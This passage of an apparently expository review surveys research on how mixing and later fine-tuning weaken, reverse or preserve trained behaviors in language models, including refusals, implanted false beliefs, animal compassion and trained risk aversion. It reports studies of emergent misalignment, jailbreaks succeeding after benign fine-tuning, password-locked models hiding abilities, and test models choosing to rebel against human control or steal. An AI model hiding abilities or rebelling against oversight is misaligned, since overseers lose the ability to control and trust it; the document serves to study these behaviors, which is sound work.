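In an appendix to the same study, the researchers tested mixing on emergent misalignment. They retrained models on dangerous financial, medical or sports advice, with and without ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Adding the conversations weakened the trace, though it remained readable, and barely changed the misalignment. The share of coherent answers that a judge scored as badly misaligned differed far more between the three subjects than between the mixed and unmixed versions of any one subject. Financial advice produced the highest share and medical advice the lowest. The models were about equally coherent with and without the conversations, so a rise in garbled answers was not hiding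 an effect. The conversations evidently had little effect on whatever direction carries the misalignment.

### Getting the behavior back

When unrelated data weakens a behavior, a developer can often compensate with more target data or a higher learning rate. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery* so they could compare models that showed the same behavior equally often but had learned it in different ways. They taught small OLMo and Gemma models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favoring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained six versions of each quirk, using SFT on conversations, SFT on documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh version put the quirk into the preference data of OLMo's actual post-training,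 the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

By adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, the team brought nearly all versions of a quirk to within six percentage points of the seventh version. The only exceptions were the OLMo models that had learned the cake facts from documents, which showed the quirk slightly less often. On prompts that should not trigger them, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of responses on average and never in more than 1%. At a ratio of one to one, then, extra training could mostly make up for dilution.

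Results from these models complicate the constant-theme explanation. Szablewski and colleagues tried to read the quirks from the models' activations with four techniques, and no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, techniques and types of model. The most consistent finding was that quirks learned within the real post-training data were often among the hardest to read. Mixing in unrelated text may therefore remove the trace less dependably than the earlier experiment with three false claims suggests. Part of the difference could come from the tuning itself, since the earlier study did not adjust its mixtures so that the models showed the belief equally strongly.

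### Steady and sudden effects of the share

In the toy model, θ* rises smoothly as the target data's share grows. Training on self-corrections produced a similar pattern. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by adding an irrelevant concept to their activations on every token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and started again, but smaller models rarely did.

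The researchers tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to correct itself. Another model wrote the training examples, which start off topic and then contain an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. One explanation of fractions, for instance, opens with Roman aqueducts. The loss covered only the text from the admission onward, so the model wasn't trained to go off topic. The researchers mixed these examples with direct answers to the same 38 questions in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% self-corrections, and tested each resulting model on about 1,400 responses. They adjusted the strength of the push for each model so that first attempts were about equally bad.

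The share of responses with a fresh start rose steadily with the share of self-corrections in the data, but the proportion of fresh starts that improved on the first attempt stayed flat. A developer who counted only the phrase "wait, that's not right" would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may have learned to word a correction without learning how to improve its answer, or the push, which continues during the second attempt, may limit the quality of that attempt. An experiment on the 70-billion-weight model gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of an off-topic answer and switched the push off, about 95% of its corrections were improvements, compared with about 50% when the push stayed on.

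The steady rise doesn't show that the direct answers diluted the habit. Raising the share of self-corrections from 10% to 90% cuts the share of direct answers from 90% to 10%, and either change could explain the rise. The direct answers also aren't unrelated data, since they respond to the same questions.

The effect of dilution can also be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-weight model memorized almost nothing when they made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-weight model, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data or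 less, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

Longer training did not help below the threshold. At a 20% share, the researchers extended the smaller model's run until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In the toy example, by contrast, a longer run makes up for the slowdown.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever lowers the average loss most. When biographies are rare in the mixture, storing one lowers the average loss less than learning another pattern in web text, so the model stores hardly any. Once their share is large enough to reverse this, the model stores a great many. A larger model has capacity left over after learning the common patterns, so it needs a smaller share of biographies to start memorizing them. Randomly discarding some biographies while keeping their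 total share the same makes each remaining person appear more often, so the model memorizes more people overall even though the data includes fewer.

Most fine-tuning is probably far from this threshold. The smaller biography set contains 1.6 million distinct facts, whereas a rule about locks or a handful of false claims about cakes takes up very little of a model's capacity. Size alone also doesn't explain why Llama 3.2 1B lost more of its implanted belief, since Gemma 3 1B is about the same size and kept more. The warning matters more to a developer who wants to teach a small model many details in a mixture, or who tests a mixture on a small model before using it on a large one.

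### How far the results carry over to production training

All these fine-tuning experiments compare a mixture with a run on unusually pure data, and companies rarely train their main models on data that pure. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an informal essay from August 2025 by Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum, argues that this limits what researchers can conclude from narrow fine-tuning. Narrow data leaves most behavior outside the loss, and it can make the trained subject so salient that it influences the model where it would normally play no part. Cloud and Slocum also suspect that behavior learned this way holds up less well when the context changes and transfers less well to related tasks.

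Models that Slocum had given false beliefs brought them up in conversations only loosely related to the subject. Slocum wanted to use these models to test whether auditors could find hidden beliefs, but this behavior made the test too easy. Models trained on a mixture with generic data still held the false belief, but it seemed less salient. This agrees with the activation-difference study but isn't independent support, because Slocum also trained that study's false-fact models.

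The evidence on fragility is thinner. A researcher who commented on the essay had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researcher described a toy comparison in which a lock added by fine-tuning was more fragile than one built in from the start of training. The researcher guessed that the published experiments therefore understated the number of examples needed to recover a hidden ability by a factor of two to ten, but had limited confidence in that range.

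Another commenter objected that every training method apart from pretraining on web text is narrow, and that the same problems show up in the leading companies' models. Someone replied that this is a matter of degree, since researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. The essay concedes that some commercial training is narrow, such as when customers fine-tune a model through a company's service, and that a well-understood mechanism can carry over from a narrow experiment to a broad one. It also suggests that a future model with bad intentions might be preoccupied with them, in which case a test model with artificially prominent bad intentions would be a fair stand-in.

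Dilution with unrelated data can make a behavior less frequent while bringing the model closer to its specification. Suppose a model brings up cakes in answers about tax law, and does so less after the developer adds web text. A count of cake mentions would show a weaker behavior, but the specification never included those stray mentions, so the model's fidelity has improved. An experiment that reports erosion therefore needs to show that the behavior declined where the developer wanted it.

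Dilution could also be worse in a company's post-training, where a single behavior may account for a tiny fraction of the examples. The mixing experiments on false claims used at most two unrelated texts per target document, and the toy example suggests that an opposing pull too weak to notice at two to one can ruin the behavior at a hundred to one. Still, OLMo learned the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues built into its real preference data well enough for them to serve as the standard for all the other versions.

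The essay recommends mixing the narrow data into a broader dataset and checking whether the effect remains. In the appendix on dangerous advice, the misalignment remained after ordinary conversations were mixed in. The constant cake theme mostly disappeared in the same test, so a method that finds hidden beliefs by looking for such a theme may work much less well on a model with a normal training history.

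## How later training on unrelated data reverses a trained behavior

Suppose the developer of the lock-refusing assistant finishes training it on refusals and then fine-tunes it on recipes. The new data has no refusals to reinforce the behavior, so even a weak opposing effect from the recipes can eventually undo the earlier training. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The problem is much older than language models, but it matters more now that companies train a model in several stages and then let customers train it further.

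In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, even when the user doesn't intend this. For example, a user who fine-tunes a model to be a better math tutor could end up with one that gives dangerous answers more readily.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of training method changes this. They used six methods to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math, engineering, law or cybersecurity questions, then tried five kinds of jailbreak prompt on the resulting models. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of grade-school math, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often with all six methods. With more training, success rates under one well-known jailbreak rose fastest for SFT and DPO. They stayed lowest for ORPO, which adds a term to the SFT loss that favors a safe response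 over an unsafe one. At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO model 8.7% of the time, and it solved 60.0% of the math problems. Inoculation prompting did almost as well on safety, at 9.3%, and much better on math, at 73.5%.

The averages over all jailbreaks and training lengths show a less clear pattern. On the math data, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT. The rate was 11.5%, the highest of the six methods, for a method that penalizes departures from the original model, although the paper credits that method with limiting the damage. On the other three datasets, the methods differed by less than two points, which is about the margin of error. These averages include the short runs, so they could hide differences that appear only in longer ones. ORPO's advantage may also come partly from the unsafe responses in its training pairs, which mean its data was not purely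 benign, though DPO had such pairs too. The study supports the older warning about harmless data more strongly than it supports a ranking of methods.

### Why harmless examples can undo earlier training

Forgetting can happen even when a single model could satisfy both the old data and the new. Let a model with two weights have the refusal tendency

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ describe the request. Lock requests have the features (0, 1). Recipe requests have the features (1, 0.5), because they share something with lock requests, such as the opening "Can you help me". Training on lock requests alone moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which gives lock requests a refusal tendency of 1, as intended. It also gives recipe requests a tendency of 0.5, which is over-refusal.

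The developer then trains on recipes to bring that 0.5 down to zero. Gradient descent can change the weights only along the recipe features, so the weights end at (−0.4, 0.8). The model no longer refuses recipes, but its tendency to refuse lock requests has dropped from 1 to 0.8.

Weights of (−0.5, 1) would have handled both lock and recipe requests correctly, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them. Without any lock requests, training stops at the first weights that fit the recipes. Rehearsal addresses this by including some earlier examples in the later run.

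If recipes had the features (1, 0), training on them would not change the refusals. A more varied second dataset can do more damage. Adding harmless requests with the features (1, −0.5) would drive both weights to zero and erase the refusals. A real model has far more weights, and so more room to fit new data without losing everything, but each new kind of example can still move the weights in another direction.

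The spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues extends this explanation to nonlinear models. If every weight change that would fit the recipes also affects the model's responses to lock requests, then fitting the recipes must change those responses.

In these experiments, how much two inputs depended on the same weight changes predicted the spillover from one to the other, but the distance between them did not. A developer therefore can't tell whether a dataset is safe to add just by checking that it never mentions locks.

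The theorem guarantees little about ordinary fine-tuning. Its overlap term depends on whichever available direction affects the other inputs least, so the guaranteed minimum change shrinks as the dataset grows and may be close to zero for a run with thousands of examples. The theorem also bounds only the size of the change, so the lock refusals could become rarer or more frequent.

### The animal-compassion experiment

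In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) measured how well a newly taught value persisted through ordinary fine-tuning. They chose concern for animals partly because it gets little attention in existing safety training, which makes the effect of new data easier to isolate.

Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. The documents linked being a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant with empathy for animals. One, a memo to a city planning commission, describes how a garden project displaced fewer urban foxes. The researchers trained another copy on a similar number of short dialogues in which an assistant gives compassionate answers to questions on topics such as the treatment of yaks on organic farms.

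Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, many of which don't raise animal welfare. A farmer might ask how to schedule aphid spraying on 1,200 acres of corn. Another language model judges each answer against whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer considers harm to animals, suggests a less harmful alternative or admits uncertainty. The score is the average share of criteria that the answers meet over 30 rounds of the test.

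Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| | Trained on documents | Trained on dialogues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary fine-tuning | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The first 2,500 examples of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the documents' advantage, even though the learning rate was only a quarter of the earlier one. The final difference is not statistically significant.

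The drop from 76.8 to 47.9 clearly shows unrelated data eroding a trained behavior. But forgetting can't explain the last row, because both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, the dialogue model's by ten points. Taken literally, these gains mean that training on material unrelated to animals made the models more compassionate toward animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the cause is a structural difference between their dialogues and the ordinary instruction data.

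Answer length is one possible explanation for the reversal. The compassionate answers in the dialogues averaged only 74 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer so briefly has little room to discuss alternatives, trade-offs and uncertainty, all of which earn points. Comparing answer lengths at each stage would test this. The benchmark also partly measures skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment with the base version of Llama, which had no such training, training on 5,000 ordinary examples raised the score from 10.2% to 17.2% or 20.4%, depending on the dataset.

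The animal documents still had an effect, even though the two models' final scores were nearly equal. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared these documents with a control set about urban density, made in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control model 44.8%. This gap of about eleven points remained after roughly the same amount of later training that had eliminated the lead over dialogues.

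The comparison between documents and dialogues also has a serious confound. Training on documents counts every token in the loss, while training on dialogues counts only the assistant's answers, so the document model learned from 5.12 million tokens and the dialogue model from 0.19 million. The 36-point lead could come from this 27-fold difference in tokens rather than from the format. The confound doesn't affect the document model's later decline, which is measured against that model's own earlier performance. Still, all the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody has checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

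In an experiment starting from the base model, SFT on ordinary data greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning with a general helpfulness score did not. Reinforcement learning may change a model's existing behavior less because it trains on the model's own responses.

### Behaviors that lasted longer

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a much more durable effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, and about 1% of one model's training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave every model the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, they tested the models on choices between two actions, using a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model trained with the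 synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

This later training was related to the target, since it included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety pairs. Yet the model with the extra documents became slightly more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples, which dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language.

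Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differed because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added them before that stage. The order of training may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary SFT also greatly reduced compassion in the experiment that began with a base model.

Quantity is another possible reason. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, around a thousand times as many as the animal study. But they didn't need to spread the documents throughout pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens at the very end of base-model training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

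The tests also differ. Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in their main test questions, each of which states the good option. ANIMA often requires the model to bring up animals unprompted, and that behavior may be easier to lose.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment in which models about the size of o4-mini were trained on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, depicting either good or bad AI behavior. OpenAI then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety examples. On the original test questions, the model trained on good behavior still did better than the one trained on bad behavior, but by less than in the earlier study. The two performed similarly on most chat tests. On tests in which the model acts as an agent,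 neither model's average score differed significantly from that of a model trained without the documents.

OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training. Some of them may have failed to generalize to more distant situations, rather than being forgotten. Anthropic, by contrast, has reported that the effects of its own alignment documents can persist through reinforcement learning.

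Later training affects a behavior very differently depending on whether the new data contradict it or are merely unrelated to it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. After 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When a test forced a choice between the two, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the motivation had survived the unrelated training.

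The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew got the job in violation of the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The conflicting examples totaled either 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), yet they outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. This may be because "choose the cheapest crew" fit all 8,192 assignments, while the charter fit only 98% of them. The unaltered assignments fit both rules, so only the replacements favored one over the other.

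Fine-tuning on part of a behavior can also weaken the rest of it. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending each line with a double semicolon. They then trained the models on coding examples that used four of the rules and left out four others. Models of every size went on to use the four demonstrated rules more often and the other four less often. For the lock assistant, a second run that demonstrated only refusals about buildings might weaken refusals about containers.

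### The rebound theory

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical account of these reversals. It predicts that a behavior is easier to reverse if the model has learned to express it in only one way.

The alignment score, S, is the probability that the model's reply belongs to a chosen set, averaged over prompts. The set might contain safe replies, positive film reviews or even harmful advice, so "aligned" here means only that a reply is in the set.

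The theory is easiest to follow if a whole reply counts as one token. Let π be the model's probabilities for all possible replies to a prompt. Let q⁺ be its probabilities given that the reply is aligned, and q⁻ its probabilities given that it is not. Then

π = S q⁺ + (1 − S) q⁻

Let d be the distribution of replies in the later training data. One step of SFT raises the scores of replies that are more common in the data than in the model's output, and lowers the scores of the others. With learning rate η, the change in scores is η K (d − π). The matrix K, called a kernel, records how much an update aimed at one reply also moves the scores of other replies. For small steps, the alignment score then changes by

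ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [ (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K d − (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K π ]

Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force. It is positive if the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its other replies. The second term, including its minus sign, is the rebound force, which depends on what the model already does.

The rebound force is the part of each training update that makes the model's current replies less likely, so it exists only while training continues. If the data match the model's current replies exactly, then d = π and the two forces cancel.

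The full theory assumes that the relative pattern of influences in K stays about the same throughout fine-tuning (the stable-kernel assumption). This is plausible for short runs with small updates. Huang and colleagues limit their claims to SFT on limited data and leave open whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

The simplest case sets K to the identity matrix, so that an update to one reply's score leaves the other scores alone. The rebound force becomes

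−S Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻)²

The sum of squared probabilities measures purity, or how concentrated the replies are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same reply and 0.1 if ten replies are equally likely.

Suppose the lock assistant refuses with probability 0.9, and its other replies are varied, with a purity of 0.05.

| How the model refuses | Purity of refusals | Rebound force | Force × S(1 − S) |
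|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | 1 | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.895 | −0.081 |
| Ten equally likely sentences | 0.1 | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.085 | −0.008 |

If the later data contain only replies that the model almost never gives, the driving force is close to zero and the rebound determines the outcome. The model with one fixed refusal then loses its behavior about ten times as fast at first as the model with ten refusals, because each update lowers a reply's score in proportion to its current probability. That probability is 0.9 for the fixed refusal and 0.09 for each of the ten.

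The speed of reversal also depends on the factor S(1 − S). The rebound force grows with S, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' description of strongly aligned states as more reversible. But for a fixed refusal, the speed is roughly proportional to S²(1 − S), which is highest when S is two-thirds. A model that refuses 99% of the time would at first change about eight times more slowly than one that refuses 90% of the time.

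Real replies have many tokens, and the full formula sums the effects at every position. Early positions usually count for more, because nearly every reply reaches them and the outcome is still open there. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the reply will almost certainly be a refusal.

The full formula also covers training on prompts that differ from the test prompts. The rebound then depends on what the model predicts for the training prompts, and K determines how the effect transfers to the test prompts. If the lock assistant assigns some probability to refusing recipe requests, training on recipes lowers that probability, and some of the change spreads to lock requests. The same thing happened in the two-weight model.

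### Four sets of refusals

Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in a large language model, so they tested whether models behave as the theory predicts. They took one public set of harmful requests and paired it with four sets of safe responses, in order of increasing variety:

- the same sentence every time, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
- ten similar one-sentence refusals, chosen at random;
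- safe responses written by another model, Qwen3-8B;
- those responses rewritten in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on each set, then fine-tuned the resulting models on either unsafe answers or unrelated general instructions from Alpaca. They repeated every run with three random seeds. Models trained on more varied responses had higher safety rates before the later fine-tuning. Models trained on less varied responses lost safety faster on both kinds of later data, even when the comparison started from equal safety rates.

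The results fit the prediction about reversal, but the four sets differ in more than variety. Responses in the first two are single sentences, while those from Qwen3-8B can address the particular request and are probably much longer. The cleaner comparisons are therefore between one sentence and ten, and between the original Qwen3-8B responses and their restyled versions.

Huang and colleagues had already used Alpaca to teach these models to follow instructions before the safety training, so the unrelated fine-tuning returned the models to familiar data. That may have sped up the reversal, but it applied equally to all four sets, so it can't easily explain the differences between them.

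The higher initial safety of the more varied sets is harder to explain with the theory. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a weaker rebound, but the one-token case implies the opposite. If the training data match the model's own refusals exactly, the driving force is 1 for a single fixed sentence and 0.1 for ten sentences. Adding the rebound gives totals of 0.105 and 0.015, so the model should learn the fixed sentence faster. Something the one-token case leaves out, such as response length or the way updates spread between prompts, must explain the result.

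Huang and colleagues advise developers to align models with diverse data, but the only diversity they tested was in how the model safely responded to the same harmful requests. Training on unrelated tasks caused part of the damage in these experiments. A developer who took the advice to mean following the refusals with recipes and programming help would be adding the kind of training that reversed the behavior.

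The animal study provides little evidence against the rebound theory, but doesn't confirm it either. Its documents repeated the same phrases much more than its dialogues did, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this repetition may have helped the documents' effect survive later fine-tuning. However, the document model lost 29 points over the first 2,500 ordinary examples, while the dialogue model gained one. Variety may not explain that difference, because the document model had much more to lose and the two datasets also differed in length, format and quantity.

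### What remains after a reversal

A behavior can partly remain in a model's weights after it disappears from the model's replies. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on a target behavior for 128 to 1,024 steps, reversing it with opposing data, and then training on the target again. They stopped each reversal when the alignment score was within half a percentage point of its original level for safe replies and film reviews, and within three points for harmful advice. All the models therefore began retraining with nearly the same score.

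The longer a model was first trained on a behavior, the faster it relearned that behavior. This was true for safe replies, harmful advice, and positive and negative film reviews. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect.

The theory explains it by separating how often a model gives an aligned reply from which aligned reply it gives. Suppose two models each refuse only 10% of the time. When the first refuses, it always uses the sentence from its earlier training, while the second chooses equally among ten sentences that include it. If their other replies have a purity of 0.05, as before, and the developer trains both models on that one sentence, the two forces add up to 0.945 for the first model and 0.135 for the second. The first model therefore relearns about seven times as fast at first, a difference that counting refusals beforehand would not have revealed.

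Huang and colleagues also found signs of such a remnant in the probabilities that reversed models assigned to the original training replies. In one series with Gemma 2 2B and safe replies, the typical probability per token was 25% before any target training. After reversal, it was 32% in a model that had received 128 steps of target training and 35% in one that had received 1,024. The increase from 25% to 32% could come partly from the reversal itself, which used answers to the same kinds of request. The further rise with longer target training is better evidence that some effect of the original training remained.

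These reversals used opposing data, so the experiment doesn't show how much remains after training on unrelated data. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap between behavior and knowledge, also after training on conflicting examples. The model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

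The lock assistant's developer could therefore use a short retraining run to estimate how much work it would take to restore the refusals, which a low refusal rate after the recipe run doesn't show. Doing the same run on a model that had never learned the refusals would make the result more informative. If the lock assistant starts refusing again much sooner than the other model learns to, the recipes had mostly suppressed the behavior rather than erased it.

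## When added examples blur a precise target

The lock assistant either refuses a request or answers it. Other target behaviors are a matter of degree, such as how cautious a model should be with money. A model can miss that kind of target in either direction, so training data that push it toward more caution can lower fidelity to the target as much as data that push it toward less.

Risk aversion in resources is a good test case because a formula can specify the intended degree exactly. An agent is risk-averse in this sense if each additional dollar, or hour of computing time, is worth less to it than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems this way in case they turn out to have harmful goals. Rebelling against human control would be a gamble for an enormous prize.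 A sufficiently risk-averse system would prefer a modest payment that it was more likely to receive, so people could afford to pay it to cooperate.

### Putting a number on caution

The essay recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent gives a gain or loss of x dollars the utility

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The coefficient α sets the degree of caution. The essay's main example is α = 0.01 per dollar, and training experiments have used the same value.

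A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. For a CARA agent it is

CE = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

where X is the gamble's uncertain payoff and E is the average over its outcomes. For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The agent prefers the coin flip to a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39 to the coin flip. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payoff, would value the flip at $50.

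The same formula gives the value of other coin flips to agents with different degrees of caution.

| Prize for winning the flip | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.99 | $4.88 | $3.80 |
| $100 | $48.75 | $37.99 | $6.93 |
| $1,000 | $379.89 | $69.31 | $6.93 |
| $1,000,000 | $693.15 | $69.31 | $6.93 |

With α = 0.01, the agent values a 50% chance of a million dollars at only $69, because its utility can never rise above zero and is already close to zero after a few hundred dollars. Yet it values a coin flip for $10 at nearly the flip's average payoff.

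CARA also makes the correct choice easy to determine. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same factor, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on how much money it already has. A developer can therefore mark an answer right or wrong without knowing how much money the model assumes it has.

Too much caution can lead an AI system to steal. In one of the essay's examples, the system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at α = 0.01 but steals above about 0.07. Too little caution makes cooperation more expensive. If rebellion has an even chance of success and the system believes it has a 51% chance of receiving the promised payment, the necessary offer is about $394 at α = 0.01 and $3.94 million at α = 0.000001. Forethought considers even the larger sum affordable for a powerful system and so calls risk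 aversion a broad target. A model could therefore miss 0.01 by a fair margin and still be useful, but one that refused every gamble would not have learned the specified behavior.

### What a few examples leave open

Examples of correct choices can all match the target and still do little to specify the degree of risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates α = 0.01 with a balanced pair of choices. The agent takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

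The paper doesn't calculate which other values of α fit this pair, but we can work them out from the formula. An agent prefers the sure $40 when its certainty equivalent for the flip is below $40, which is true for any α above 0.0082. It prefers the chance of $600 when its certainty equivalent for that chance is above $5. For a very cautious agent, this certainty equivalent is close to ln(4)/α, so it stays above $5 until α reaches about 0.277. The two examples therefore fit any α from about 0.008 to 0.28. Agents in that range value the coin flip at anything from $40 down to $2.50, and the more cautious ones would steal the $10.

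Some of the constitutions Dhoot and colleagues wrote include two more example preferences: a sure $3,000 over a 10% chance of $100,000, and a 95% chance of $2,000 over a sure $150. The $3,000 example doesn't narrow the range of α, since any α above 0.00004 fits it. The $150 example lowers the upper limit from 0.277 to 0.020. Together, the four examples limit α to between 0.008 and 0.020.

Two well-chosen examples would specify α more precisely than these four. If the agent prefers the flip to a sure $37, and a sure $39 to the flip, α must lie between 0.0091 and 0.0109. How precisely examples specify a degree depends mainly on how close they are to the point where the agent should switch choices, and depends little on their number or the variety of sums in them.

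### Examples in which neither option is better

The most informative example of all is a tie. If the agent is indifferent between the coin flip and a sure $37.99, α must be 0.01. Tie training, which *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) credits to Moya and colleagues, adds such cases to preference data. Each tied pair gets a randomly chosen winner, or appears twice with each option winning once. In the second version, if d is the difference r(A) − r(B) between the two responses in the DPO formula, the loss for the pair is

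−log σ(βd) − log σ(−βd)

which is lowest at d = 0. For an ordinary pair the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data show only which response should be ahead. A tie also shows by how much: not at all.

Moya and colleagues developed the method to stop models from relying on irrelevant features. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of their work, describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention center determined which hotel was better. Street numbers, lobby sizes and other irrelevant details were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. On a test that reversed this correlation, a model trained on ordinary preferences chose the better hotel 64% of the time. Adding near-ties that differed sharply in the irrelevant details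 raised this to 87%, while adding near-ties that differed little in those details raised it to 77%. All three models scored 91% or 92% on hotels like those in training.

The models with ties had more training data, but a related experiment suggests that quantity wasn't the reason. A small neural network trained on ordinary pairs scored about 25% on the reversed test, whether it had 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it scored about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

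### From small gambles to enormous ones

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that learns caution from small gambles stays cautious when the stakes are enormous. This matters because developers can't safely or affordably train a system on real opportunities to seize vast resources. The training gambles had prizes of at most $100, and the stakes in the tests were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

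The team trained Qwen3-8B in several ways. SFT used 1,000 worked answers that reasoned from the CARA formula. Their version of tie training was also SFT, but it replaced 300 of the 1,000 questions with ones where two or three options tied for best. DPO used 600 pairs, each favoring the CARA answer over the one with the highest average payoff. The tests offered a "cooperate" option, which the target agent would choose, and a "rebel" option with a higher average payoff but a lower chance of success.

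At astronomical stakes, the original model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% after SFT or tie training and 52% after DPO. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, raised it to 39%. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different figures: 2.45% before training, then about 65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO. In both sets of figures, the best models still chose to rebel in roughly three in ten cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

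Gambles with astronomical stakes are a demanding test of whether caution carries over, but they measure its degree poorly. When every gain is far above a few hundred dollars, all gains have almost the same utility, so a CARA agent picks the gamble with the smallest chance of gaining nothing or losing money. Agents with α = 0.001 and α = 0.1 would nearly always make the same choice at these stakes. The difference between them appears in gambles for tens or hundreds of dollars.

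In a separate experiment, the team trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It scored reasoning with the right degree of caution higher than risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Choosing between two written answers is easier than producing the right one, but the result shows that a model can learn to distinguish the right degree of caution from too little or too much.

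Tie training and SFT did about equally well in Qwen3-8B, although exact ties should in principle have taught the degree better than ordinary questions. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the comparison on four newer models, averaging the cooperate rate over medium, high and astronomical stakes. Tie training reached 89% on Gemma 4 31B, compared with 47% for SFT, but scored 3 to 17 points lower than SFT on the other three. With one run per method and model, these results don't establish when ties help.

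### Describing a character

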